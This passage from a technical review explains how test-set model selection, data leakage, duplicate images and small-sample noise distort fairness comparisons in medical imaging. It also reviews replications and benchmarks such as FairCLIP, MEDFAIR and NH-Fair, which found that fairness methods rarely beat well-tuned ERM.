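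Selection on the test set can also hide an accuracy gap between groups. Suppose every setting has a true accuracy of 90% for a large group and 85% for a small group of 200. If the researcher picks the setting with the best test score in the small group, that group's score rises to 89.7%. The large group's score stays near 90% because chance variation in the two scores is unrelated, so the measured gap is about 0.3 points instead of the true 5.

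In reality, the errors of different settings are not independent, because every setting faces the same test patients. A patient with an unusual X-ray may fool all 20 models. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, part of the error is common to all of them and gives the researcher nothing to select on. The expected excess becomes

1.87 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

With ρ = 0.8, the 4.7 points shrink to 2.1, and the fairness method with a true accuracy of 82% would on average no longer overtake the baseline. The table below gives the excess in percentage points for several group sizes, for 20 settings with a true accuracy of 85%.

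| Patients in the group | Standard error | Excess, independent settings | Excess, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

Correlated errors make the false lead smaller but not less frequent. If the errors of all 21 candidates, including the baseline, are equally correlated, each still has an equal chance of coming first, apart from ties, so the baseline loses 20 times out of 21. Similar settings therefore don't make a paper more reliable if it reports only which method ranked first.

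Selecting settings on the test set inflates scores most for small groups, because their scores are the noisiest, and these are often the groups that fairness methods are meant to help. A 10% test split of Fitzpatrick17k contains roughly six malignant cases with the darkest skin type. If a model's true sensitivity for these cases is two in three, it has a 9% chance of detecting all six. With 20 independent settings, the chance that at least one detects all six is 84%, and a researcher who selects on the test set would report perfect sensitivity for this group.

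The calculation is harder for real experiments. Settings usually differ in true quality, so part of the best setting's lead is real. The number of candidates is also hard to count. A researcher who trains for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and keeps the epoch with the best test score has chosen among 200 models, but neighbouring epochs are so similar that these amount to far fewer independent candidates.

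### FairCLIP and its replication

Selection on the test set also turned up in the code of FairCLIP, a fairness method that Luo, Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. It builds on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP can classify an eye scan by checking whether "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma" matches it better. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on eye scans paired with summaries of clinical notes, and added a fairness penalty:

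loss = CLIP loss + λ · Σ_g d(scores of all patients, scores of group g)

The scores measure how well each patient's scan matches that patient's note. The Sinkhorn distance, d, is roughly the amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. The penalty is smallest when the scores have the same distribution in every group. Luo and colleagues reported that it improved both performance and fairness.

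In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) reran the official FairCLIP code. Luo and colleagues, who developed FairCLIP, had trained a separate model for each attribute. The dataset has 7,000 training, 1,000 validation and 2,000 test samples, but the code selected the best model on the test samples. Bakker and colleagues selected it on the validation samples instead, kept the published hyperparameters, ran each experiment three times and averaged the AUROCs.

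| Attribute in the penalty | Original, plain fine-tuning | Original, FairCLIP | Replication, plain fine-tuning | Replication, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 67.8 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| Gender | 67.8 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| Ethnicity | 67.8 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| Language | 67.8 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 64.2 |

The ranking reversed for all four attributes, and so did the fairness results for race. In the original paper, FairCLIP reduced the difference between racial groups in the share of patients flagged from 15.4 to 6.1 points, but in the replication it increased this difference from 8.8 to 11.8. For ethnicity and language, FairCLIP still narrowed the difference but levelled down, with a lower AUROC for every group than plain fine-tuning.

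The change in model selection probably does not explain the whole reversal. Removing test-set selection should lower scores on average, yet the score of plain fine-tuning rose by 2.3 points. FairCLIP's scores fell by 4 to 6 points, which is more than selection would normally add. If half of the 2,000 test patients have glaucoma, an AUROC of 70% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the best of 20 independent candidates would score about 2.2 points too high, and the best of 100 about 2.9. Scores also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 4.2 points for FairCLIP. Isolating the effect of selection would require applying both selection rules to the same trained models, which Bakker and colleagues do not report doing.

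The published hyperparameters may still have favoured FairCLIP in the replication. Bakker and colleagues kept them because their own search found nothing better on the validation set. They suspect this is partly because the original researchers chose the hyperparameters using the test set. If so, FairCLIP lost the comparison despite keeping part of the advantage from that tuning.

Bakker and colleagues also found that the code did not implement the penalty that the paper describes. They wrote a version that did and tuned it for gender. Compared with plain fine-tuning, its AUROC was about the same for gender (70.0%) and slightly higher for language (71.0%), but for race it was only 59.5%. With the larger network, the official version did worse than plain fine-tuning for race and gender, about the same for ethnicity and slightly better for language. On a second dataset, of faces, plain fine-tuning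 and the fairness versions all had AUROCs between 98.1% and 98.2%.

The penalty worked as designed, reducing the distance for Black patients from about 12,000 under plain fine-tuning to 31 under FairCLIP for race. But equalising the scores did not make the diagnoses fairer or more accurate. Bakker and colleagues wrote to the original researchers about their preliminary results and received no reply. *FairEnc* (2026), a later paper on glaucoma detection, still credits FairCLIP with reducing bias and describes two newer methods that extend it.

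### Repeated lesions and duplicate photographs

The best-documented cases of the same patient appearing in both training and test data come from skin image datasets. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) examined DermaMNIST, a low-resolution version of HAM10000 that researchers use for quick benchmarks. HAM10000 has 10,015 images of only 7,470 lesions, because doctors photographed many lesions more than once. DermaMNIST splits the data by image rather than by lesion.

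Abhishek and colleagues matched the file names in each part of the split to HAM10000's lesion numbers and found 641 lesions in both the training set and the test set. The lesion numbers were incomplete, so the researchers also used software to find the 1,000 most similar pairs of images and checked by eye those with different lesion numbers. They found 18 more pairs that showed the same lesion. To correct the split, they moved 778 of the 2,005 test images, or 39%, into the training set.

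After the correction, the accuracy of a standard network rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, although one would expect it to fall if leakage had inflated the scores. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, because the corrected version has a larger training set and a different test set. The removed images may have been harder than the rest. The same network scored 67.6% on a separate test set of 1,511 images, but those images also differ from HAM10000 in other ways. The effect of the confirmed overlap on the scores is therefore unknown.

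Researchers in other fields have tested the effect of leakage more directly. Abhishek and colleagues cite warnings from studies of tissue slides, mammograms, retinal scans and brain scans that performance can be inflated when data from one patient appear on both sides of a split. They also cite a survey of 294 articles in 17 fields that found leakage in every field. These findings concern overall model performance. They make it plausible, but do not show, that leakage also changes fairness rankings, especially if some methods memorise more than others.

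The photographs in Fitzpatrick17k come from two online atlases of skin disease, and many appear more than once, sometimes cropped, mirrored or at a different resolution. Abhishek and colleagues used software to compare all 137 million possible pairs. A reviewer then checked the 1,425 most similar pairs and confirmed 1,402 as duplicates. Some photographs had as many as ten copies.

The labels on these copies also matter for fairness research because they often disagree. In 803 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images have different skin-type labels, and in 199 the labels differ by more than one step on the six-step scale. A random split can therefore put a photograph labelled as light skin in the training set and its copy, labelled as darker skin, in the test set. If both copies land in the test set, they can count towards two different groups, which makes any real difference between the groups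 harder to detect. The diagnoses conflict in 93 pairs, so a model that gives the same answer for both copies can be marked right on one and wrong on the other.

Fitzpatrick17k also had no test set. Its creators divided the images into 12,751 for training and 3,826 for validation, stopped training at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, and reported results on the same validation images. According to Abhishek and colleagues, four later papers repeated this mistake. All four propose fairer or less biased skin classifiers, among them FairDisCo and XTranPrune. Abhishek and colleagues did not rerun these methods, so their audit does not show whether the rankings would change.

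Abhishek and colleagues released a cleaned version with 11,394 images and separate training, validation and test sets. When they repeated the original paper's seven experiments on it, three scores fell and four rose. Accuracy fell from 26.7% to 4.7% on photographs that a dermatologist had verified, and rose from 20.2% to 24.1% on a random split.

The researchers attribute the differences to duplicates and the missing test set. This cannot be the full explanation, since removing leakage should not raise scores. They had also removed almost a third of the images and retuned the hyperparameters for each experiment. Measuring the inflation would require a simpler experiment in which the same model is trained with and without copies of the test images, using the same amount of training data and the same test set.

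### Test images in pretraining data

Researchers can split their own data correctly and still test on images that were used to pretrain their encoder. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built disease classifiers on public encoders. They split the data by patient wherever the data identified patients, and fitted feature scaling on training images only. They then compared their test images with the published pretraining list of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder. The list contained 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images, or 91%. It included every test image from CheXpert and the NIH collection, 91% of those from MIMIC-CXR and 86% of those from PadChest.

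RAD-DINO's developers trained it without disease labels, so it could not have memorised diagnoses. The risk is greater for a second encoder, from the software library TorchXRayVision, because its developers trained it with labels on data that include the same four collections.

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the two encoders, which left 91 of their 117 chest X-ray models, and their conclusions held. Within hospitals, racial groups still differed in false positive rates but not significantly in AUROC. The difference in false positive rates was significant in 89 of the 91 models, compared with 114 of the original 117. Models built on an encoder with random weights and no pretraining showed the same pattern. The only new result was a barely significant difference in AUROC between the sexes in one model (p = 0.049).

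This is good evidence that pretraining overlap did not produce these gaps. A gap compares groups within one model, so it changes little if the overlap helps every group about equally. The overlap is more likely to distort a ranking of encoders, because RAD-DINO could adapt to these test images during pretraining, while a general-purpose encoder may not have seen them. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether the overlap changes such a ranking, so this remains possible.

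Overlap between pretraining and test data also weakens tests at other hospitals. If a team uses RAD-DINO to train a classifier on MIMIC-CXR and then tests it on CheXpert, the encoder has already been trained on images from the test hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend testing encoders on hospitals that are absent from every pretraining set. Researchers can check this only if developers disclose which datasets they trained on, as RAD-DINO's developers did.

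## Benchmarks that rerun many methods under one protocol

Bakker and colleagues reversed FairCLIP's ranking by rerunning the method with a different selection rule, but they tested only that one method. In a benchmark, one team runs a dozen methods on the same data splits, with the same network and comparable tuning effort. In the two large image benchmarks, no fairness method reliably beat a well-tuned ERM, although the statistical tests could have missed quite large differences.

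### MEDFAIR and its three selection rules

Zong and colleagues presented MEDFAIR at ICLR in 2023. Results from earlier papers could not be compared because the papers used different datasets, networks and selection rules. The team trained over 7,000 models, running eleven algorithms, including ERM, on ten medical imaging datasets. The smallest dataset has 110 brain scans, and the largest is MIMIC-CXR.

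Zong and colleagues studied three rules for choosing among an algorithm's candidate models on the validation set.

- Overall: take the model with the best score over all patients.
- Minimax Pareto: discard any model if another is better for one group and no worse for the rest. From what remains, take the model with the highest worst-group score.
- Distance to the ideal point: note the best score that any candidate reached for each group. These scores together form the ideal point. Take the model closest to it.

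In an invented example, ERM produces four candidates, and 80% of the validation patients are men. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Candidate | Men | Women | Overall | Worst group | Distance to ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 92 | 76 | **88.8** | 76 | 7.0 |
| Run 2 | 89 | 82 | 87.6 | 82 | **3.2** |
| Run 3 | 84 | 83 | 83.8 | **83** | 8.0 |
| Run 4 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 80 | 12.4 |

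The overall rule selects run 1, the distance rule selects run 2, and the minimax Pareto rule selects run 3. Run 4 has no gap between the sexes, but runs 2 and 3 are better for both, so a researcher would choose run 4 only if the gap were the sole criterion.

Switching from the overall rule to the minimax Pareto rule raises women's accuracy from 76% to 83% without any fairness method. A paper that used the minimax Pareto rule for its own method and the overall rule for ERM could therefore report a seven-point gain even if its method had no effect.

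Adding a model nobody wants can also change which run the distance rule picks. If a fifth run is right for 99% of men and 60% of women, the ideal point moves from (92, 83) to (99, 83). Run 1 is then the closest, at 9.90 points, compared with 10.05 for run 2.

Zong and colleagues applied all three rules to their ERM models. The minimax Pareto rule had an average rank of about 1.5 on worst-group AUROC (1 is best, 3 is worst) and the overall rule about 2.5, a statistically significant difference. The minimax Pareto rule did not significantly lower overall AUROC. A developer can therefore improve the worst group's score, with little loss in overall AUROC, by choosing differently among existing models.

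They then used the minimax Pareto rule to choose a model for every algorithm. No algorithm was significantly better than ERM on worst-group AUROC, the group gap or overall AUROC. For the tests under distribution shift, they ran the models chosen on one dataset on another, pairing CheXpert with MIMIC-CXR and two collections of brain scans with each other. Again no algorithm significantly beat ERM, and some that had ranked above it on same-distribution data ranked below it.

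### Seven datasets and separate tuning

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, went beyond medicine with a benchmark called NH-Fair. It uses four datasets of photographs of people (CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace and Facet), two of skin images (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k) and one of bird pictures (Waterbirds). They compared ERM with thirteen other methods, all built on the same small pretrained network. For each method on each dataset, they searched 100 to 200 settings, including the learning rate and the optimiser, which is the algorithm that updates the network's weights. They averaged the final results over five runs. The benchmark took over 10,000 GPU hours.

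The table shows worst-group scores, in percent, for ERM and four of the methods compared with it. The scores are AUROCs for the two skin datasets and accuracies for the others.

| Dataset (groups) | ERM | RandAugment | FSCL | DFR | MCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (sex) | 83.76 | 83.89 | 82.56 | 83.78 | 77.13 |
| UTKFace (race) | 91.78 | 92.19 | 92.62 | 91.60 | 91.63 |
| FairFace (sex) | 66.34 | 67.69 | 64.64 | 62.45 | 65.62 |
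| Facet (sex) | 64.25 | 64.94 | 65.02 | 63.10 | 64.21 |
| HAM10000 (age) | 84.68 | 84.67 | 85.89 | 82.49 | 80.29 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin type) | 88.39 | 90.15 | 89.77 | 88.57 | 90.49 |
| Waterbirds | 84.20 | 84.52 | 86.28 | 89.09 | 84.83 |

RandAugment is a form of data augmentation that randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images without using groups. Tan and colleagues left out its colour changes because these could alter skin tone. FSCL trains the network to give images of the same class similar features even when they come from different groups. DFR takes an ordinary network and retrains only its last layer on a small set balanced by group. MCDP adds a penalty for differences between the groups' score distributions.

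RandAugment had the best results. It raised the overall score on all seven datasets and the worst-group score on six, with a tie on HAM10000, and added only about 2% to the training time. It generally helped both groups, but on five of the seven datasets it helped the better-served group slightly more, so the gap was wider than under ERM. These results do not support the claim in Tan and colleagues' abstract that augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains".

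By contrast, on CelebA, the penalty method MCDP cut the gap between the shares of men and women it labelled wavy-haired from 33 points to 7, but also lowered accuracy by about six points for both sexes. This is the levelling down that Zietlow and colleagues described. GapReg, a related penalty method, did worse than ERM for both groups on five of the seven datasets.

MCDP's results on HAM10000 look even more suspicious. Its gaps for demographic parity and equalised odds were both below half a point. Write π for the prevalence in a group. If sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in groups A and B, the shares flagged differ by

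(π_A − π_B) × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Both gaps can then be zero only if prevalence is equal across groups or the model flags healthy people as often as sick ones. If malignant lesions are noticeably more common in patients over 60, as is likely, MCDP's decisions must be close to useless at the threshold used, perhaps because it flags almost nobody. Its AUROC of 83% is compatible with this, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold chosen.

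### How far ERM depends on tuning

Tan and colleagues conclude that many fairness methods do not reliably outperform a well-tuned ERM. They also trained ERM with four common optimisers to measure how much difference the tuning makes. These are the worst-group scores on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.76 | 82.85 | 83.30 | 83.62 |
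| Facet | 64.25 | 63.09 | 62.23 | 62.99 |
| HAM10000 | 84.68 | 81.74 | 84.38 | 81.98 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 88.39 | 87.91 | 90.45 | 90.40 |
| Waterbirds | 83.72 | 84.20 | 86.25 | 87.10 |

No optimiser is best in every case. A paper that used Adam throughout would give empirical risk minimisation (ERM) a worst-group AUROC of 81.74% on HAM10000, three points below its score with SGD, and a fairness method could appear to beat ERM by making up that difference. In 23 of the 35 combinations of seven datasets and five measures, the choice of optimiser caused more variation than batch size or network size. Pretrained weights also improved overall performance, most clearly on small datasets.

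By this standard, even NH-Fair's own ERM could have been better. The main comparison covered only the SGD and Adam optimizers. On Fitzpatrick17k, ERM ranked twelfth on worst-group AUROC among the thirteen methods that ran on every dataset, but it would have ranked second with AdamW. On Waterbirds, Adagrad would have moved it from tenth to second, and a larger network would have raised its worst-group accuracy from 84.20% to 88.51%.

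These figures show that a rank in the middle of the table can reflect the optimiser more than the method. They do not show that ERM is the second-best method on those datasets, because the other methods might have gained just as much from AdamW or Adagrad, and choosing the optimiser from these scores would be selection on the test set.

### Verdicts that did not carry over to test data

Tan and colleagues chose their ERM model by the distance rule. For every other method, they compared each candidate's validation scores with those of the chosen ERM model and sorted the candidates into four zones:

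1. both groups do better than under ERM;
2. the worse-served group does better and the better-served group does worse;
3. both groups do worse;
4. the better-served group does better and the worse-served group does worse.

They took a candidate from the highest zone that contained one, but never from zone 4. In zones 1 and 2, they chose the candidate with the smallest gap. In zone 3, they chose the candidate closest to ERM, because a model that guesses at random can also have a small gap.

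They then recorded which zone the chosen model fell into on the test data. The post-processing toolkit OxonFair cannot handle FairFace, which has seven classes, so the counts here exclude OxonFair. For the other twelve rival methods on seven datasets, the zone was the same on validation and test data in 46 of 84 cases (55%), though this share varied widely between methods.

| Method | Datasets where both groups beat ERM, validation | The same, test | Datasets with the same zone |
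|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| FSCL | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Mixup | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| MCDP | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Resampling | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| GroupDRO | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DFR | 7 | 2 | 2 |

On the validation data, DFR looked as good as RandAugment, improving both groups on every dataset, but on test data it improved both on only two. Luck in choosing among 100 or more candidates probably explains part of the difference. DFR's validation scores may also have been inflated because they were computed partly on data used to train its last layer. Its search included an option to add training data to the balanced set used for that layer, which suggests that the set came from the validation data.

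Both groups did better than under ERM in 28 of the 84 cases, and both did worse in 37. In 11 cases the model landed in zone 4 on the test data, although the selection rule excludes that zone. A hospital that checked a fairness method only on its validation data would often be wrong about whether the method helps or harms.

### Different rules for ERM and its rivals

The comparison between ERM and the other methods is not quite even, because they were selected by different rules. ERM was chosen for being close to the best scores for both groups. For a method with candidates in zone 1 or 2, the chosen candidate was one with a small gap, even if another was more accurate for everyone.

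Tan and colleagues also report that the result on HAM10000 reverses when they choose both the ERM and GroupDRO models by best overall score.

| Model and selection rule | Overall AUROC | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, best overall | 88.27 | 83.61 | 5.30 |
| GroupDRO, best overall | 88.96 | 85.23 | 4.33 |
| ERM, distance rule | 88.35 | 84.67 | 4.11 |
| GroupDRO, zone rule | 87.66 | 83.98 | 4.98 |

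GroupDRO beats ERM on all three measures under the common rule but loses on all three under the separate rules of the main comparison. Neither ranking is secure, because the scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 to 3.0 points between runs. On Fitzpatrick17k, the separate rules favour GroupDRO instead. Its gap is wider than ERM's under the common rule (3.55 against 3.01) but narrower under the separate rules (1.92 against 2.92).

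The zone rule makes sense for a developer who already has a good ERM model and is deciding whether to replace it. The minimax Pareto rule that Zong and colleagues applied to every algorithm is better for ranking methods against each other.

### Why gains come easily on Waterbirds

Waterbirds consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to recognise the type of bird, and the background serves as the sensitive attribute. The background is a useful clue to the type of bird in the training set, so a network can learn to rely on it instead of on the bird's features.

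Nine of the twelve rivals had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds, but only two did on CelebA and two on FairFace. Tan and colleagues suspect that the kind of shortcut in Waterbirds is easier to remove than differences between real groups of people, and that papers relying on Waterbirds overstate what their methods can do. They recommend datasets with socially meaningful groups. Fitzpatrick17k is an exception in their results. Eleven of the twelve rivals had higher worst-group AUROC than ERM on that dataset, but a different optimiser would have lifted ERM almost to the top.

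The type of test set may explain the results as much as the type of bias does. Tan and colleagues split the six datasets of people at random, but for Waterbirds they used the split supplied with the dataset. Its training images are divided 74% to 26% between two backgrounds, while its test images are divided equally. Waterbirds is therefore the only one of the seven datasets with a deliberately shifted test set, and according to the theory of same-distribution tests, removing a shortcut should help only there. Separating the two explanations would require testing the methods on images of people, using a test set in which a known shortcut no longer works.

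Accuracy by background also hides most of a model's reliance on the background in Waterbirds. A model that relies on the background misclassifies water birds on land and land birds on water. Each background then contains one type of bird that the model classifies well and one that it classifies badly, so the two accuracies can be similar. ERM's accuracy differed by only 2.9 points between backgrounds, but when Tan and colleagues compared the backgrounds separately for each type of bird, the average difference was 33 points. The fairness methods DFR and resampling reduced this difference to 2 and 9 points, while the best optimiser for ERM reduced it only to 26.

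### What the rank tests can detect

Both image benchmarks base their claims about significance on the Friedman test and the Nemenyi test, which work on ranks.

1. On each of N datasets, rank the k methods from 1 (best) to k. Then average each method's ranks over the datasets.
2. With the Friedman test, check whether the average ranks are further apart than they would usually be if every dataset put the methods in a random order.
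3. If they are, compare pairs of methods with the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The constant q grows with the number of methods, because more methods mean more pairs that could differ by luck. For thirteen methods at the usual 5% level, it is about 3.31. With seven datasets, as in NH-Fair, the critical difference is

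CD = 3.31 × √(13 × 14 / 42) ≈ 6.9

The ranks only run from 1 to 13, so a gap of more than 6.9 is very hard to reach. The worst-group scores that Tan and colleagues published give average ranks of 3.3 for RandAugment, 4.4 for FSCL and 6.0 for ERM. FIS, which adds training examples according to their estimated effect on accuracy and fairness, comes last at 10.7. RandAugment and FIS are the only pair more than 6.9 apart.

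None of the twelve other methods could have beaten this ERM significantly. A method that came first on all seven datasets would have an average rank of 1. ERM would drop by at most one place on each dataset, to an average rank of 7 at worst, so the difference would be at most 6, which is too small to be significant. For RandAugment's lead of 2.7 ranks to be significant among thirteen methods, the benchmark would need about 45 datasets.

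In a direct comparison, however, RandAugment had a higher overall score than ERM on all seven datasets. If the two were equally good, this would happen by luck once in 128 times. But RandAugment was singled out because it did best of the twelve methods compared with ERM, and the chance that at least one of twelve would beat ERM on every dataset by luck could be as high as 12 in 128, or 9%. This is suggestive evidence for augmentation, and a new test of RandAugment alone on fresh datasets could settle the matter.

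Zong and colleagues had more rankings to compare, because some of their datasets record several attributes and they ranked the algorithms separately for each combination of dataset and attribute. Their ten datasets give 20 combinations. If all of them entered the test, the critical difference for eleven algorithms was about 3.4 ranks. The shifted tests have at most ten combinations, which raises it to about 4.8 or more. The formula also treats the combinations as independent, although CheXpert's combinations with age, sex and race all use the same X-rays. Nine of the 20 combinations come from datasets with fewer than 600 images or scans, where the order of the algorithms must be partly random. This randomness pulls all average ranks towards the middle and makes real differences harder to find.

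Ranks also don't show the size of a difference. DFR's lead of nearly five points over ERM on Waterbirds and RandAugment's lead of 0.13 points on CelebA both count as first places. LAFTR, an adversarial method, ranked first on Facet with a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%. But its results had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs, while nearly all the other methods stayed below 1.7, so one or two unusual runs probably account for its first place.

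A result of "not significantly better than ERM" is therefore weak evidence that a method is no better than ERM. Supporting a claim of equality requires specifying the smallest difference that matters, say one point of worst-group AUROC, and showing that the data rule out anything larger. Neither benchmark does this. They do show that papers claiming a clear general advantage over ERM, often from two or three datasets, had too little evidence.

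### The case for the methods

Some methods did well consistently. In MEDFAIR, SWAD had the best average rank for both worst-group and overall AUROC, on same-distribution and shifted tests. It averages the network's weights over many training steps, which tends to make the model less sensitive to small changes. SWAD and RandAugment both ignore group membership, and Zong and colleagues note that such methods can improve results for every group and still widen the gap between groups. FSCL, which does use group membership, came second to RandAugment on worst-group score in NH-Fair and is the best evidence there for a purpose-built fairness method.

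Zong and colleagues also defend the methods that did badly, arguing that each addresses a particular fault in the data. Resampling is meant for groups of unequal size, and disentanglement for misleading correlations. Real datasets can have both faults as well as wrong labels, so a method that fixes only one may show no overall benefit. They suggest that SWAD does well because it assumes nothing about the source of the bias.

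DFR's results in NH-Fair fit this explanation. DFR was designed to handle misleading correlations, and it ranked first on Waterbirds, where such a correlation is the only problem, and last on FairFace. Its average rank of 7.6 makes it look mediocre, even though it works very well on one kind of problem. The same explanation applies to Reweighing, which did well on Stanley and colleagues' synthetic brains.

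The defence only helps developers who know which source of bias affects their data. Tan and colleagues did not try to identify the sources of bias in their datasets, because each dataset tends to have several. A developer also can't safely try every method and keep the one that does best on validation data. DFR, for example, had seven successes on validation data but two on test data. Until there is a reliable way to diagnose the bias, augmentation or weight averaging is a sensible first choice, and a specialised method needs a specific reason.

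### Benchmarks on tables of personal data

Outside imaging, researchers have standardized different parts of the protocol. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) focused on data preparation after noticing that papers reported accuracies up to 17 points apart on the same census dataset. They ran 45,079 experiments on fourteen datasets, mostly tables but also photographs of faces, with one stopping rule and one procedure for preparing and splitting the data. They tested only fairness methods that change the training itself.

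HSIC, a penalty on the statistical dependence between a model's predictions and the sensitive attribute, achieved the best balance between accuracy and fairness, though it did less well on images. Adversarial debiasing gave erratic results, and increasing its fairness setting did not reliably make the model fairer, whereas it did for the other methods. Fairness scores also fluctuated more than accuracy during training, so how fair a model appears can depend on when training stops.

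Han and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. They plot the results for many penalty weights, and a reader who picks the best point on the plot is using test data to choose the weight. They also found that several popular datasets are poorly suited to benchmarking. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, for example, the equalised-odds gap between the sexes under ERM was 14 points, with a standard deviation of 12 over ten runs. With that much variation, a method could seem to remove the gap only because it was run on a different split.

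Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared other fairness methods with the simplest one, group-specific thresholds. They argue that earlier comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. First, researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal across groups, while other methods could leave a small gap. Suppose a new method is 82% accurate with a 5-point gap, and thresholds on an ERM model are 79% accurate with no gap. Thresholds that also allow a 5-point gap might reach 82% too. Second, a new method may use a better underlying model, which would raise its accuracy regardless of how it handles fairness.

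They correct for unequal models by "unprocessing" them. They take the risk scores of a fairness-constrained model and choose the threshold for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. This recovers an unconstrained version of the model, and they can then apply fair thresholds to that version too.

1. Train 1,000 models on each dataset, with 50 random settings for each of 20 algorithms.
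2. Unprocess all of them on the validation data and keep the single most accurate one, whatever its gap.
3. For each permitted equalised-odds gap, from zero upwards, find the group thresholds that give this model the highest accuracy on the validation data.
4. Compare the results on the test data with all 1,000 original models.

Cruz and Hardt repeated this in eleven settings on six datasets, training 11,000 models. In every setting, the one chosen model with thresholds applied matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. This agrees with a theorem of Hardt, Price and Srebro that thresholds are close to optimal when the risk scores are close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt think modern methods for tabular data come close to meeting that condition. They did not test images, where the condition is less likely to hold.

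The other methods can still be useful. In three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. Thresholds also have drawbacks, because they require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Exact equality can also force all groups but one below their best accuracy, partly by randomising some decisions, which is another form of levelling down.

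According to Tan and colleagues, the ABCFair benchmark (2024) covers only tabular data and keeps hyperparameters fixed, which may misrepresent some methods. They describe another benchmark, FairMedFM (2024), as covering large pretrained models for medical images. The table compares the four benchmarks with detailed results.

| Benchmark | Data | What was equal for all methods | How the final model was chosen | Best performer |
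|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | 10 medical image datasets | Network, splits, selection rule | Minimax Pareto | SWAD, not significantly |
| Tan and colleagues | 7 image datasets | Network, splits, search budget | Distance rule for ERM, zones for the rest | RandAugment, not significantly |
| Han and colleagues | 14 datasets, mostly tabular | Data preparation, stopping rule | Fixed stopping rule | HSIC |
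| Cruz and Hardt | 6 tabular datasets | Permitted gap, underlying model | Highest accuracy after unprocessing | Group thresholds |

The four lists of winners have no method in common, but they hardly contradict each other, because the winning methods were seldom tested against each other. For example, Han and colleagues did not test thresholds, and Cruz and Hardt did not test HSIC. The benchmarks also used different measures: RandAugment and SWAD lead on worst-group performance, while HSIC and thresholds lead on accuracy once the gap has been reduced to a chosen size.

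The benchmarks mostly agree where they overlap. In experiments by Han and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, penalties on the difference between groups reduced the kind of gap they targeted, usually with some loss of accuracy. Methods that remove group information do not consistently outperform ERM. LAFTR has an average rank of 6.1 on worst-group score in NH-Fair, compared with 6.0 for ERM, and did not significantly outperform ERM in MEDFAIR. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, an early method for learning fair representations achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

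## Gaps and rankings produced by chance

Every benchmark score comes from a limited number of patients, so groups' scores differ somewhat by chance even when a model serves all groups equally well. These differences appear as unfairness in the group gap, and because the gap can never be negative, averaging it over many test sets does not bring it down to zero.

### A fair model with a six-point gap

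Suppose a model detects exactly 80% of sick people in each of four groups, and the test set contains 200 sick patients from each group. The measured sensitivity of one group then has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.83 percentage points

The highest of four random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.03 standard errors above the mean, and the lowest lies 1.03 below it. The expected gap is therefore

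2.06 × 2.83 ≈ 5.8 points

On average, measured sensitivity is about 82.9% in the best group and about 77.1% in the worst, although the model is fair, with a true sensitivity of 80% in every group. The gap exceeds 10 points in one out of twenty test sets. The table gives the expected gap, in percentage points, for other numbers of patients and groups, with the same true sensitivity.

| Sick patients per group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
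|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| 800 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 3,200 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

For this reason alone, a model tends to look less fair on an attribute with many small groups, such as age in ten-year bands, than on sex, and merging groups makes the same model look fairer.

The bias is largest when the groups are truly equal, which makes successful fairness methods look worse than they are. With two groups of 200 sick patients whose true sensitivities differ by 10 points, the measured gap averages almost exactly 10 points. If a method removes that difference completely, the measured gap still averages 3.2 points, so the method appears to have left about a third of the difference.

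### Subtracting the noise

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the best-minus-worst gap. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six measures came out too high. For one of them, the variance of the group scores, they derived the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

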